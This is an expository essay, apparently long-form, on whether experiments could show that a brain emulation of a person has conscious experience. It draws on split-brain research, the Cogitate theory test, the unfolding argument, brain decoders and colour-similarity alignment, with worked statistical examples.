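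A control experiment makes this clearer. The laboratory records every signal that the machine sends while the volunteer looks at an apple. Later it switches the machine off and plays the recording into the same fibres, with the living hemisphere in as nearly the same state as possible. The volunteer should again report an apple, although no artificial hemisphere is running. The recording would soon fail in a longer test, because it can't respond to signals from the living hemisphere. But while it works, the volunteer's report doesn't depend on any experience in the machine.

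Watanabe defends the test as meant for the volunteer, who will see for himself, not for the people listening. But the volunteer's conviction would rest on the same signals whether or not the copy had experience, and people are poor at noticing this kind of loss. Split-brain patients don't usually complain that half the world has disappeared, even though the speaking hemisphere no longer receives that half directly.

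The split-brain evidence is disputed. Yaïr Pinto and his colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in the visual field, in words or with either hand, but couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto thinks the operation divides perception but not consciousness. If he is right, people can have a single consciousness without most of the fibres that Watanabe wants to imitate, and a volunteer's sense of unity would be even weaker evidence about the machine.

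Watanabe also sees the joined hemisphere as a way to upload a living person. In the version described on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, surgeons connect each half of the brain to an empty artificial hemisphere, wait for the person's consciousness to merge with both, and then join the two artificial halves. The procedure might matter to anyone worried about whether the copy is the same person, but it doesn't improve the evidence about experience, because the final report would come from a machine.

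### Being copied to find out

Making a copy and asking it what being a copy is like, as some suggest, would not show whether it has experience. Suppose the woman agrees to the scan because she thinks nobody will know until somebody tries it. When the copy starts, it remembers wondering whether the scan would work and says, sounding relieved, that it did. A copy that functionally matched her would say this on every view in the table, including those on which it feels no relief. A secret signal wouldn't help either. If she had planned to raise her left hand only if she was really conscious, the copy would remember the plan and raise its simulated hand whether or not it was conscious.

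If the copy has experience, it may know this simply by having it, but it can't pass that knowledge on. More volunteers wouldn't help, because every view predicts the same reports from them.

Suppose the laboratory invents a scan that leaves the woman unharmed. She wakes up in her own body, and the copy speaks to her through a loudspeaker. She can judge better than anyone whether it talks as she does. But she doesn't feel what it feels, if it feels anything, so she has learned no more than her brother has about whether it has experiences.

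### Testing theories on people first

The other strategy starts with people, whose reports of experience nearly everyone accepts. Researchers use those reports to test theories of what experience depends on, then check whether the copy has what the best-supported theory requires.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test, which compared two prominent theories. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. In integrated information theory, the basis of experience is mainly at the back. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand what would count as a failure.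 The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team recorded 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

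| What the team looked for | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what someone sees | The back of the brain, with nothing to gain from adding the front | The prefrontal cortex must carry it too | Both areas revealed the kind of picture, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays in view | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of responses |
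| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the areas that recognise the picture, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure found no link to the front, though an exploratory one did |

A program could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, compared with about 70% using recordings from the front and 50% by guessing. Adding the front recordings to those from the back didn't improve its accuracy.

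The results contradicted some of each theory's predictions. Lasting synchrony at the back of the brain was central to integrated information theory, so its absence was the most direct challenge to that theory, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the team needed to look. The missing response at the front of the brain was harder for workspace theorists to explain away, because the same method found such responses elsewhere. The consortium declined to name a winner and pointed out that supporters of either theory could revise their claims about brain areas while keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core.

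Reactions have been mixed. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that many experts signed an open letter calling integrated information theory unscientific after the team announced its first results in 2023. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) argues that the results of such experiments count against types of prediction more than against particular theories, because several theories make the same predictions about the same brain areas. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that in October two senior consciousness researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth.

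*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for comparing the same theories in monkeys and mice. Another consortium will study the blind spot, the small patch of each eye's view where the retina has no receptors. According to its *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, integrated information theory predicts that differences in how neurons connect will distort the space people experience, even where the neurons are inactive.

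The Cogitate experiment's main limitation for judging a copy is that it tested predictions about where and when a brain is active. A functional match of the woman would simulate the front and back of her brain, with activity in the same places at the same times, so it would satisfy whichever theory the experiment had supported. According to integrated information theory, such a copy on an ordinary computer would not have her experience. The experiment would not have tested that claim even if it had confirmed all of the theory's predictions.

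### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises a stronger objection, that no experiment based on reports could test such a claim. The objection applies to theories on which experience depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another. Integrated information theory, for example, holds that there is no experience in feedforward networks, where signals only move onward, unlike in recurrent networks, where they can return to where they started. But a feedforward network can reproduce any recurrent network's outputs from the same inputs, to any desired accuracy.

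*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a small example. In a recurrent network of four units, each unit holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, each unit becomes 1 if the other three contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The units are unreliable and follow this rule correctly only 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. Without errors, the influence of the other units would cancel out after two steps, and unit 1 would return to its starting value. With errors, it does so with probability

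$$\frac{1 + (0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70)}{2} \approx 0.578$$

where each number in the brackets is twice a unit's reliability, minus 1.

The feedforward network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it and is right about 69.7% of the time. After two steps, unit 3 holds unit 1's starting value if both copies were right or both were wrong:

$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578$$

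Someone who sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later therefore can't tell which network produced it. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has none.

These two networks match only after exactly two steps, and a longer match requires a larger feedforward network. A recurrent network of $n$ units running for $T$ steps needs a feedforward equivalent of $n(T+1)$ units, in effect a copy of the network for every step. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons were one unit and each step lasted a millisecond, one second would take about 86 trillion units. Doerig and colleagues agree that such a brain is impractical. They think brains are recurrent because feedback saves space and energy, which would explain why feedback accompanies consciousness in people even if consciousness doesn't consist of feedback.

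The argument by Doerig and colleagues applies even if only part of the brain is replaced. Surgeons could, for example, replace the areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same spikes to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that she enjoys the sound of the drizzle. Some theories hold that feedforward systems have no experience. If their supporters accept that she hears as before, the theories are wrong about what hearing requires. If they say her experience has changed, they are relying on a difference that no report could reveal. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

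The same problem arises for the content of experience. Doerig and colleagues show how to build a network that outputs a report of seeing a cat but, according to integrated information theory, experiences the smell of ham. The builder inserts a recurrent circuit with the structure that the theory assigns to that smell, then adds a feedforward circuit that cancels the recurrent circuit's effect on the output.

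### Why the problem spreads to other theories

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) generalise the argument to almost any theory that predicts experience from what happens inside a system. In a typical experiment, researchers collect a report $r$ and internal measurements $i$, such as a brain scan. They infer an experience, $\text{inf}(r)$, from the report and use the theory to predict one, $\text{pred}(i)$, from the measurements. The theory passes if the two agree.

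Now replace the system with another that gives the same report but has different internal measurements, $i'$, for which the theory predicts a different experience:

$$\text{pred}(i) \neq \text{pred}(i')$$

The inferred experience is $\text{inf}(r)$ in both cases, so it can't match both of the conflicting predictions. Either the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems, or the same report doesn't indicate the same experience in both.

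The woman and her copy are such a pair, since both say that their knee hurts. If the copy runs on an ordinary computer, integrated information theory predicts that she feels pain and the copy feels almost nothing. Anyone who accepts both reports must reject the theory, while someone who accepts only hers has already assumed that the copy's reports don't count. Nothing the copy says can then test that assumption.

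A theory can avoid such conflicts by making experience depend only on what a system can report. Its predictions then always match the system's reports, but Kleiner and Hoel point out that experiments can't test a theory that fits every possible result.

The state of the brain determines both the brain scan and the person's report of their experience, and no separate instrument measures the experience. Other sciences don't have this problem. To test the theory that temperature depends on the motion of molecules, for example, physicists can measure the motion separately from the temperature, which they read from a thermometer.

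Researchers dispute how many theories this affects. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory, because a feedforward network can also broadcast information. Kleiner and Hoel reply that other systems, such as an enormous table of answers, might give the same reports without broadcasting anything. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) makes the same point by swapping a program for the shortest one that computes the same function. But Ganesh claims to prove in *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) that no damaging swap exists for a broad class of functionalist theories.

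Whether swaps that preserve every response are a problem for a functionalist theory depends on how much of a system's internal workings the theory treats as relevant to experience. Pelczar's version considers only inputs and outputs, so it avoids the problem, but reports can't test it. Chalmers's version doesn't avoid it, because it implies that a faithful copy would have the woman's experience but doesn't imply this for a lookup table that gives the same answers. Reports can't confirm a difference in experience between the copy and the table, just as they can't confirm one between neurons and chips.

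### Replies, and what they mean for a copy

Supporters of integrated information theory answer that researchers are allowed to use what they know about a system's internal workings. According to the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they consider it fair to trust a human's report more than a black box's, because they know the human has a human brain. This is sensible, and similar to how people discount what a mimic says. But knowing what is inside a system helps only if researchers already know which internal features matter.

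*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) adds that the reply undermines itself. If experience can vary freely while reports stay the same, people's reports about their own experience aren't trustworthy either. Yet integrated information theory starts from what people find when they examine their experience.

One could also accept reports only from humans. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would throw away evidence from animals. If an octopus writhed when injured and a theory predicted that it felt nothing, researchers would have to accept the prediction. The restriction would also exclude every report from a copy. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) makes a related demand that researchers fix the rule for inferring experience before they see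 any results. Otherwise they could accept the copy's reports when these suit their theory and reject them when they don't.

The most persuasive reply is that scientists routinely extend theories beyond the cases they can test. For example, astronomers apply physics tested on Earth to the inside of stars. If integrated information theory correctly predicted how perceived space is distorted around the blind spot, and no rival theory did, people should take its other predictions more seriously, including those about copies.

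The person who gave functionalism a 60% chance, biological views 25% and integrated information theory 15% would revise those figures if the blind-spot result were three times as likely under integrated information theory as under the others. Integrated information theory would rise to 35% and functionalism would fall to 46%. The estimated chance that a copy on an ordinary computer has the woman's experience would also fall from 60% to 46%.

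But a functionalist could accept that connections shape the space we experience and add that simulated connections do the same. Both views would then predict the same result in people, so the experiment wouldn't favour integrated information theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) identifies a similar ambiguity in recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual experience requires signals to return to earlier areas. The theory could mean that the algorithm must contain such loops, in which case a faithful copy has them, or that the physical parts must form the loops, which they might not do in an ordinary computer. Every experiment on a human brain fits both readings, because a brain has both kinds of loop.

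This limits how confidently anyone can deny experience to a perfect emulation. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) quotes Seth, Block and Tononi, who wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious". Fleming objects that they define intelligence so broadly that any ability scientists can measure in a machine counts as intelligence instead of consciousness. By that standard, nothing a copy did could count as evidence that it is conscious. Their view may still be right, but support for it has to come from theory and from analogy with living things. The unfolding argument doesn't show that the copy feels anything either, because sceptics and believers expect the same reports from it.

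### From healthy adults to less certain cases

Researchers could extend existing tests a little at a time instead of relying on one theory. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) discusses how tests developed on healthy adults might apply to brain-injured patients, infants, animals and machines. Researchers can check a test against the reports of people who can speak, then try it on slightly less certain cases and see whether it agrees with other tests there. Each agreement gives them more reason to extend the test further.

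One test sends a magnetic pulse through the skull and measures how complex the brain's electrical response is. Doerig and colleagues accept that such measures track consciousness in people. Values are low in coma, higher in patients who show slight signs of awareness, and highest in people who are awake. Some patients recover and can say what they remember, which gives doctors a partial check on the earlier result.

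The copy doesn't have an obvious place in this sequence:

| Case | Can describe its experience | Organised like an adult human brain | Made of living cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unresponsive patient | Only after recovery | Partly | Yes |
| Newborn baby | No | Partly | Yes |
| Octopus | No | No | Yes |
| Faithful copy of the woman | Yes | Yes | No |

This is the same difficulty the agnostics raise. If a test succeeded in every other case in the table, we would know that it works across many kinds of living brain, but not whether it works without living cells.

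The pulse test also doesn't specify where to apply the pulse. Testers could apply a simulated pulse to the copy's simulated neurons, and a copy that functionally matched the woman's brain would respond with the same complexity. Or they could disturb the computer's memory cells, where a change affects nothing else until a processor reads it. The two measurements might give opposite results for the same copy, and to choose between them, testers would have to decide whether experience depends on organisation or hardware.

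Brains that are part tissue and part chip would be intermediate cases between the octopus, which has living cells, and the copy, which has none. Researchers could increase the artificial share a little at a time and repeat every test at each stage. But if the chips worked perfectly, the results would never change, so any change would mean that the chips were not working perfectly.

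## Predicting a particular experience and checking the prediction

If the copy does have experience, a doctor who wants to try a drug on it should know before giving a dose whether the drug will make the copy feel sick or frightened. The computer holds every number that describes the copy's brain, but the doctor still has to predict a feeling from those numbers and then check whether the prediction was right.

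### What a laboratory can do with a copy

Technicians can read every simulated neuron in a brain copy, pause the program, save its state and restart it from there. Researchers record only a small part of a living brain, and never find it in the same state twice.

Asking about an experience can change it, and restarting the copy from a saved state helps with this problem. Technicians could save the copy's state while it looks at a painting, restart it from that moment 50 times with a different question each time, and run it once more with no question. All 51 runs would share the same past, so every answer would concern the same moment, at least as far as the copy remembered it. Technicians could also silence one group of neurons, replay the moment and see which answers changed. If the moment was painful, though, each replay might hurt as much as the first time.

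### Whether the numbers are enough

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that someone could know every objective fact about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like to perceive with it. In Frank Jackson's 1982 version, a scientist called Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical, but later retracted the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* recounts.

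An older example is closer to the situation of the copy's operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes a Martian, whom Herbert Feigl imagined in 1958, who can predict everything people will say and do but has no compassion or sense of humour. The Martian knows when people will laugh but not what it is like to find something funny. The operators could make equally good predictions by running a duplicate of the copy slightly ahead, with the same inputs and random numbers. If the duplicate said "that hurts", so would the copy. But this wouldn't help a doctor who wanted to spare the copy pain, because the duplicate would already have felt whatever the copy was about to feel.

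Unlike the Martian, the operators have felt pain, so they are more like Marianna, a character invented by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna also grew up in black-and-white surroundings, but has since seen red, blue, green and yellow objects, though never the sky. She knows what the four colours look like to her, but not which of them other people see when they look at the sky. The operators likewise know what nausea, fear and burning feel like, and need to find out which of these the copy has. They would be in Mary's position only if the woman had experiences they had never had, such as seeing a bright blue whenever she read the digit 4, as some people with synaesthesia do.

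Philosophers have answered Jackson in several ways:

- Daniel Dennett thought that someone who really knew everything physical would recognise red at once, and would not fall for a trick with a blue banana.
- David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but no new facts.
- Earl Conee held that she becomes acquainted with red, which is neither a new fact nor an ability.
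- Many physicalists think she learns an old fact in a new way, as someone might know that the morning star is a planet without knowing this of the evening star.
- Daniel Stoljar replies that nobody yet knows all the physical facts, so nobody can tell what Mary could work out from them.

Most people agree with Jackson that Mary would not know what seeing red is like, though not necessarily with the conclusion he draws from it. In one survey, 82% of non-philosophers said she would not know.

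Apart from Dennett's and Stoljar's, these replies defend physicalism but don't make the operators' task easier. If Mary lacks only an ability, or only a new way of thinking about a fact, she still can't get it by reading more numbers. Someone in Marianna's position needs less than Mary does. She could learn from other people which brain activity goes with which colour, and then look for that activity in a new brain. This works only if the same activity goes with the same colour in the new brain.

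### Reading content from a brain

A decoder is a program that learns which brain activity goes with which experience. For example, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at pictures, and train the program to infer each picture from the activity. They then test it on recordings left out of the training.

One recent decoder produces sentences describing a video that a person is watching. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used functional MRI to record the brain activity of six people as they watched short videos, each of which had 20 written captions. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the decoder learned to predict those numbers from brain activity. To turn a prediction back into words, a second language model started from a meaningless symbol and revised it over 100 rounds, keeping changes that brought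 the meaning closer to the prediction. The result was a description of the video.

Horikawa compared each description with the captions of 100 videos, and the description was closest to the right caption about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The participants also recalled videos from memory, and the same decoder, trained only on viewing, identified nearly 40% of these in the best participants. Shuffling the words of a description made it a poorer match, so the decoder had captured something about who did what to whom, such as the difference between "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird".

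The decoder captures much less than a whole experience. Strangers wrote the captions, and Horikawa had told them to describe what was visible, so the descriptions rarely mention emotion. The main results average five brain recordings for each video. Activity from reading the verbal cue that told participants which video to recall could also have lingered into the recall period, although decoding worked less well while they were reading it. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction of what is in someone's mind.

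Imagined scenes are generally harder to decode than seen ones. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, compared published results for five image decoders and found that accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. Scores for imagined pictures are also less certain, because nobody else can see what a person imagined. Researchers instead compare the decoder's picture with a substitute, usually a photograph the person memorised earlier. In the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, nobody had found a way to score a reconstruction of something the person had made up from a concept.

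A convincing picture may also depend very little on the brain data, because many decoders pass their output to an image generator that makes realistic pictures from almost any input. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have obtained convincing "reconstructions" even from randomised brain data, by generating many images and choosing the best. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) is about this problem. Anyone who decodes a copy should therefore also test the decoder on scrambled activity. If the resulting pictures match the copy's descriptions just as well, the match doesn't come from the copy's activity.

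### From one brain to another

To read a copy with a decoder trained on a person, the laboratory has to transfer the decoder from one brain to another. Researchers already do this between people. Bannert and Bartels recorded the brain activity of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows, and could tell which colour a person was seeing using decoders trained only on other people's brains, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*. Bartels told Science News, for *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that the result can't show how it feels to see red.

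Decoders for complex images and language also transfer to new people, with some loss of accuracy. *ZEBRA* (2025) describes an image decoder that, without retraining, works about as well on new people as decoders adjusted to each person. The similar decoder in *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) was slightly less accurate for people it had not learned from. The paper also shows that responses to the same image vary between people and between repeated viewings by the same person. Huth and Tang (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, developed a way to transfer language decoders between people, to help patients who can't understand language well enough to train a decoder of their own. Wang (2025) describes a shared decoding framework tested on 159 people and four languages.

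Even so, more data from one person can help more than data from more people. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) concluded this from 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people. The woman should therefore spend many hours in a scanner before anyone copies her brain. Her own decoder should then work better on her copy than on her sister. If it works equally well on both, the copy may be no closer to her than her sister is, at least in the patterns that the decoder uses.

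### Trying the woman's decoder on her copy

None of these studies proposes a test for brain copies, but their methods suggest one:

1. Record the woman's brain while she sees, touches and recalls hundreds of things, and have her describe each experience herself.
2. Train a decoder on most of the recordings, check it on the rest, and make no further changes to it.
3. Calculate, from the copy's simulated neurons, what the same scanner would have recorded.
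4. Give the copy new things to see, touch or recall. For each one, have the decoder choose the best of 100 descriptions, and seal its choice.
5. Ask the copy what it experienced, and have someone who doesn't know the sealed choice match its answer to one of the same 100 descriptions.

The third step could be difficult because a model made only of neurons has no blood flow for functional MRI to track. The laboratory would need a second model of how neurons affect blood flow, and if the test failed, the error might be in this second model. Electrode recordings would be easier to simulate but would cover less of the brain.

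Suppose the sealed choice matches the woman's description in 40 of 100 trials and the copy's in 37. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so these trials show no clear difference in how well the decoder works on the two. With scrambled activity, the decoder should be right in about 1 trial of 100.

The decoder is useful because it learned its pairings from the woman, although the operators could predict the copy's words much more accurately by running a duplicate ahead. If the decoder works on the copy, the copy's descriptions go with the same patterns of activity as hers did, which is good evidence of a functional match. But the matching patterns may have less to do with the experience than they seem to. Reviewers of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* pointed out that a decoder may work for both pictures and text because people picture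 what they read. A decoder trained on the woman's pain might similarly be detecting her urge to pull her hand away.

The decoder predicts descriptions because it was trained on descriptions. If the copy saw green where she had seen red, but had the same activity and called the color "red", the decoder would predict "red" and the prediction would count as correct.

Decoding content from brain activity also does not show that anyone is experiencing that content. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* describes a model that takes any sentence, such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera", and predicts the brain activity of a person looking at the scene it describes. A decoder could probably recover the bearded man from the predicted activity, even though nobody had seen him.

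The decoder would be most useful if the copy couldn't speak. Suppose a fault has damaged its speech, and the decoder finds activity that accompanied severe pain in the woman. The copy can't tell the operators whether it is in pain, but they have a good reason to pause the program.

### Comparing how experiences relate to one another

Another approach is to ask how similar red seems to other colours, rather than what red is like. If two people have the same experiences, those experiences should resemble one another in the same ways. Researchers would normally compare two people's judgements about the same red patch, but this assumes that the patch produces the same experience in both, which is the point in dispute.

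Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed that assumption by matching the judgements without labels. A small invented example shows how. One person rates how different three colours look, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference between red and orange is 2, between orange and blue 8, and between red and blue 9. A second person's ratings come without names, only as P, Q and R:

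| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| P and R | 2 |
| P and Q | 8 |
| Q and R | 9 |

The only perfect match is P as orange, Q as blue and R as red. If the second and third ratings had both been 9, nobody could have detected a swap of P and R.

The real experiment used 93 colours, which can be matched in about $10^{144}$ ways, far too many to try. The team used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which searches for the matching $\Gamma$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

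$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 \, \Gamma_{ik} \Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the difference one group sees between colours $i$ and $j$, $D'_{kl}$ is the difference the other group sees between colours $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the method matches $i$ with $k$. The sum is small if pairs that look alike to one group are matched with pairs that look alike to the other. Because the search can get stuck on a poor answer, the team ran it 200 times for each comparison and chose the best result before looking at the labels.

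The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red–green colour blindness. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the team pooled the judgements of 128 people at a time. They made each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The correlations in the table, which do use the labels, come from one example of each comparison.

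| Groups compared | Correlation using labels | Best match is the same colour | Same colour is among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 0 | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Matching colour-blind people's experience to everyone else's without labels almost completely failed, probably because reds and greens look much more alike to colour-blind people. The method can therefore detect a difference that a tester might have missed by looking only at the correlation of 0.66, which could suggest that the two groups' experience was roughly similar. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes how Moriguchi and colleagues used a similarity task to compare young children with adults and found nearly the same arrangement of colours in both.

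These results concern groups, and comparing individuals will take further work, according to the University of Tokyo's announcement of the colour study. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements. At five seconds each, the woman could judge every pair of colours in about six hours. She should do this twice, to measure how consistent her judgements are.

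Asking the copy to judge similarities is better than asking it to describe what it sees. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, researchers tried to align how people judged materials by eye with how they described them. The two agreed about broad categories but not about individual items, so two people could give much the same description of experiences that differ in detail.

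### What a perfect alignment leaves open

John Locke imagined two people whose colours are swapped, so that a tomato looks to one of them as grass looks to the other, though both call the tomato red. If only red and green were swapped in the copy, its similarity judgements would reveal this, because an orange would look to it more like a lime than like a tomato. The philosopher Keith Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a hidden difference would have to affect all the colours together.

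Any rearrangement of the familiar colours may change at least one of the relations between them. The label-free matching usually put each colour at or near its proper place, which suggests that few other arrangements fit equally well. The brain also treats opposite colours unequally. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color* reports that V4, an area of the primate visual cortex, responded more strongly to red than to green (1.55 against 1.14) and to blue than to yellow (1.61 against 1.08). A person whose wiring had swapped red and green would therefore probably differ measurably from others.

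This evidence is less reassuring for a copy. A functional match has the same wiring, the same unequal responses and the same judgements as the woman, but these might not come with the same qualities of experience. Playing a tune in a higher key changes every note but keeps every interval, even if the tune has no symmetry. Likewise, the copy's colours could all be different from hers, perhaps ones no human has seen, and still be related to one another exactly as hers were.

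Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not as sufficient. Allen objects to the stronger claim that the same structure means the same experience. Both cite language models as a reason for caution. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita's team found that a language model's judgements of colour similarity could align with those of people with typical vision, but the team doesn't conclude that the model sees colours.

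An experience could also be weaker throughout. If every colour looked half as vivid to the copy, and every difference between colours half as large, the pattern of differences would be unchanged. Some versions of the method would hide this weakening even if it showed in the scores. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) adjusts two sets of similarity scores to remove overall differences in scale before comparing the emotions that the clips evoke. That makes sense if one person uses bigger numbers than another, but it would also remove the difference between a vivid experience and a faint one. Testers should therefore compare the unadjusted scores as well, though even those would look normal if the copy had come to rate its own largest difference as a 10.

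### Twenty heat stimuli

Pain is where a hidden difference in strength would matter most. In an invented example, the woman rates 20 heat stimuli on her forearm from 0 to 10 before the scan, and rates them again a week later. Her two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.80. The copy receives the same stimuli through its simulated skin, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.76 with her first set. Measured against her self-consistency, the copy scores

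$$\frac{0.76}{0.80} = 0.95$$

The copy's ratings have to be compared with one set of hers, because averaging her two sets would cancel some of her random variation. If the two sets are equally reliable, a perfect copy's ratings should correlate with the average at about 0.84, and a correlation of 0.76 would be only 0.90 of that.

With 20 stimuli, the 95% confidence interval for the copy's correlation runs from about 0.48 to 0.90, so the copy might be nearly perfect or quite poor. Even if testers knew the woman's own figure exactly, they would need about 750 stimuli to have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.76 from one of 0.80, and the copy may feel every burn.

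A high correlation is also easy to get, because hotter things hurt almost everyone more. A thermometer doesn't vary from day to day as she does, so its readings could correlate with her ratings at up to $\sqrt{0.80} \approx 0.89$, well above the copy's correlation. To learn anything specific to the woman, testers should keep the temperature constant and vary things that affect people differently, such as where the heat is applied, how long it lasts and whether she expects it.

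Similar ratings can come even from people whose experiences clearly differ. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, participants with and without red-green colour blindness said which emotions they associated with colours. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.80 when participants looked at colour patches and at 0.82 when they only read the colours' names. People seem to know which feelings are supposed to go with red whether or not they see it in the usual way. The copy might likewise know from the woman's memories how a person rates a burn.

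A correlation also doesn't reveal a constant difference between two sets of ratings. If the copy rated every stimulus three points lower than the woman did, the correlation would still be 0.76, so testers need to compare the average ratings too. The table shows which differences they could then find.

| What is different about the copy | Correlation | Average rating | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
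| It confuses burning with pressure | Probably lower | May change | Errors in telling stimuli apart |
| Its pain signals are weaker, and it rates them lower | Same | Lower | It pulls away later |
| Its pain signals are weaker, but it has adjusted its ratings | Same | Same | It pulls away later |
| Its signals and behaviour match hers, but the pain hurts less | Same | Same | None |

With only 20 stimuli, the ratings give modest support to the claim that the copy distinguishes and reports heat much as she did. To cover the effects of pain as well, testers could measure how long the copy keeps its simulated arm in place, how badly the heat disrupts its arithmetic, and how much of a reward it gives up to avoid another burn. Measuring the woman's pupils could provide a check that doesn't depend on words. *Pupil size reveals the perceptual quality and effortless nature of synesthesia* applies such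 a check to colours that only the person reporting them can see. A copy with simulated eyes could take the same test.

If the copy matched her on all of these but felt less pain, its weaker pain would have to make it flinch, lose concentration and pay for relief exactly as her stronger pain had made her do. A functionalist would deny that this is possible, but someone who thinks that pain depends on living cells could accept it.
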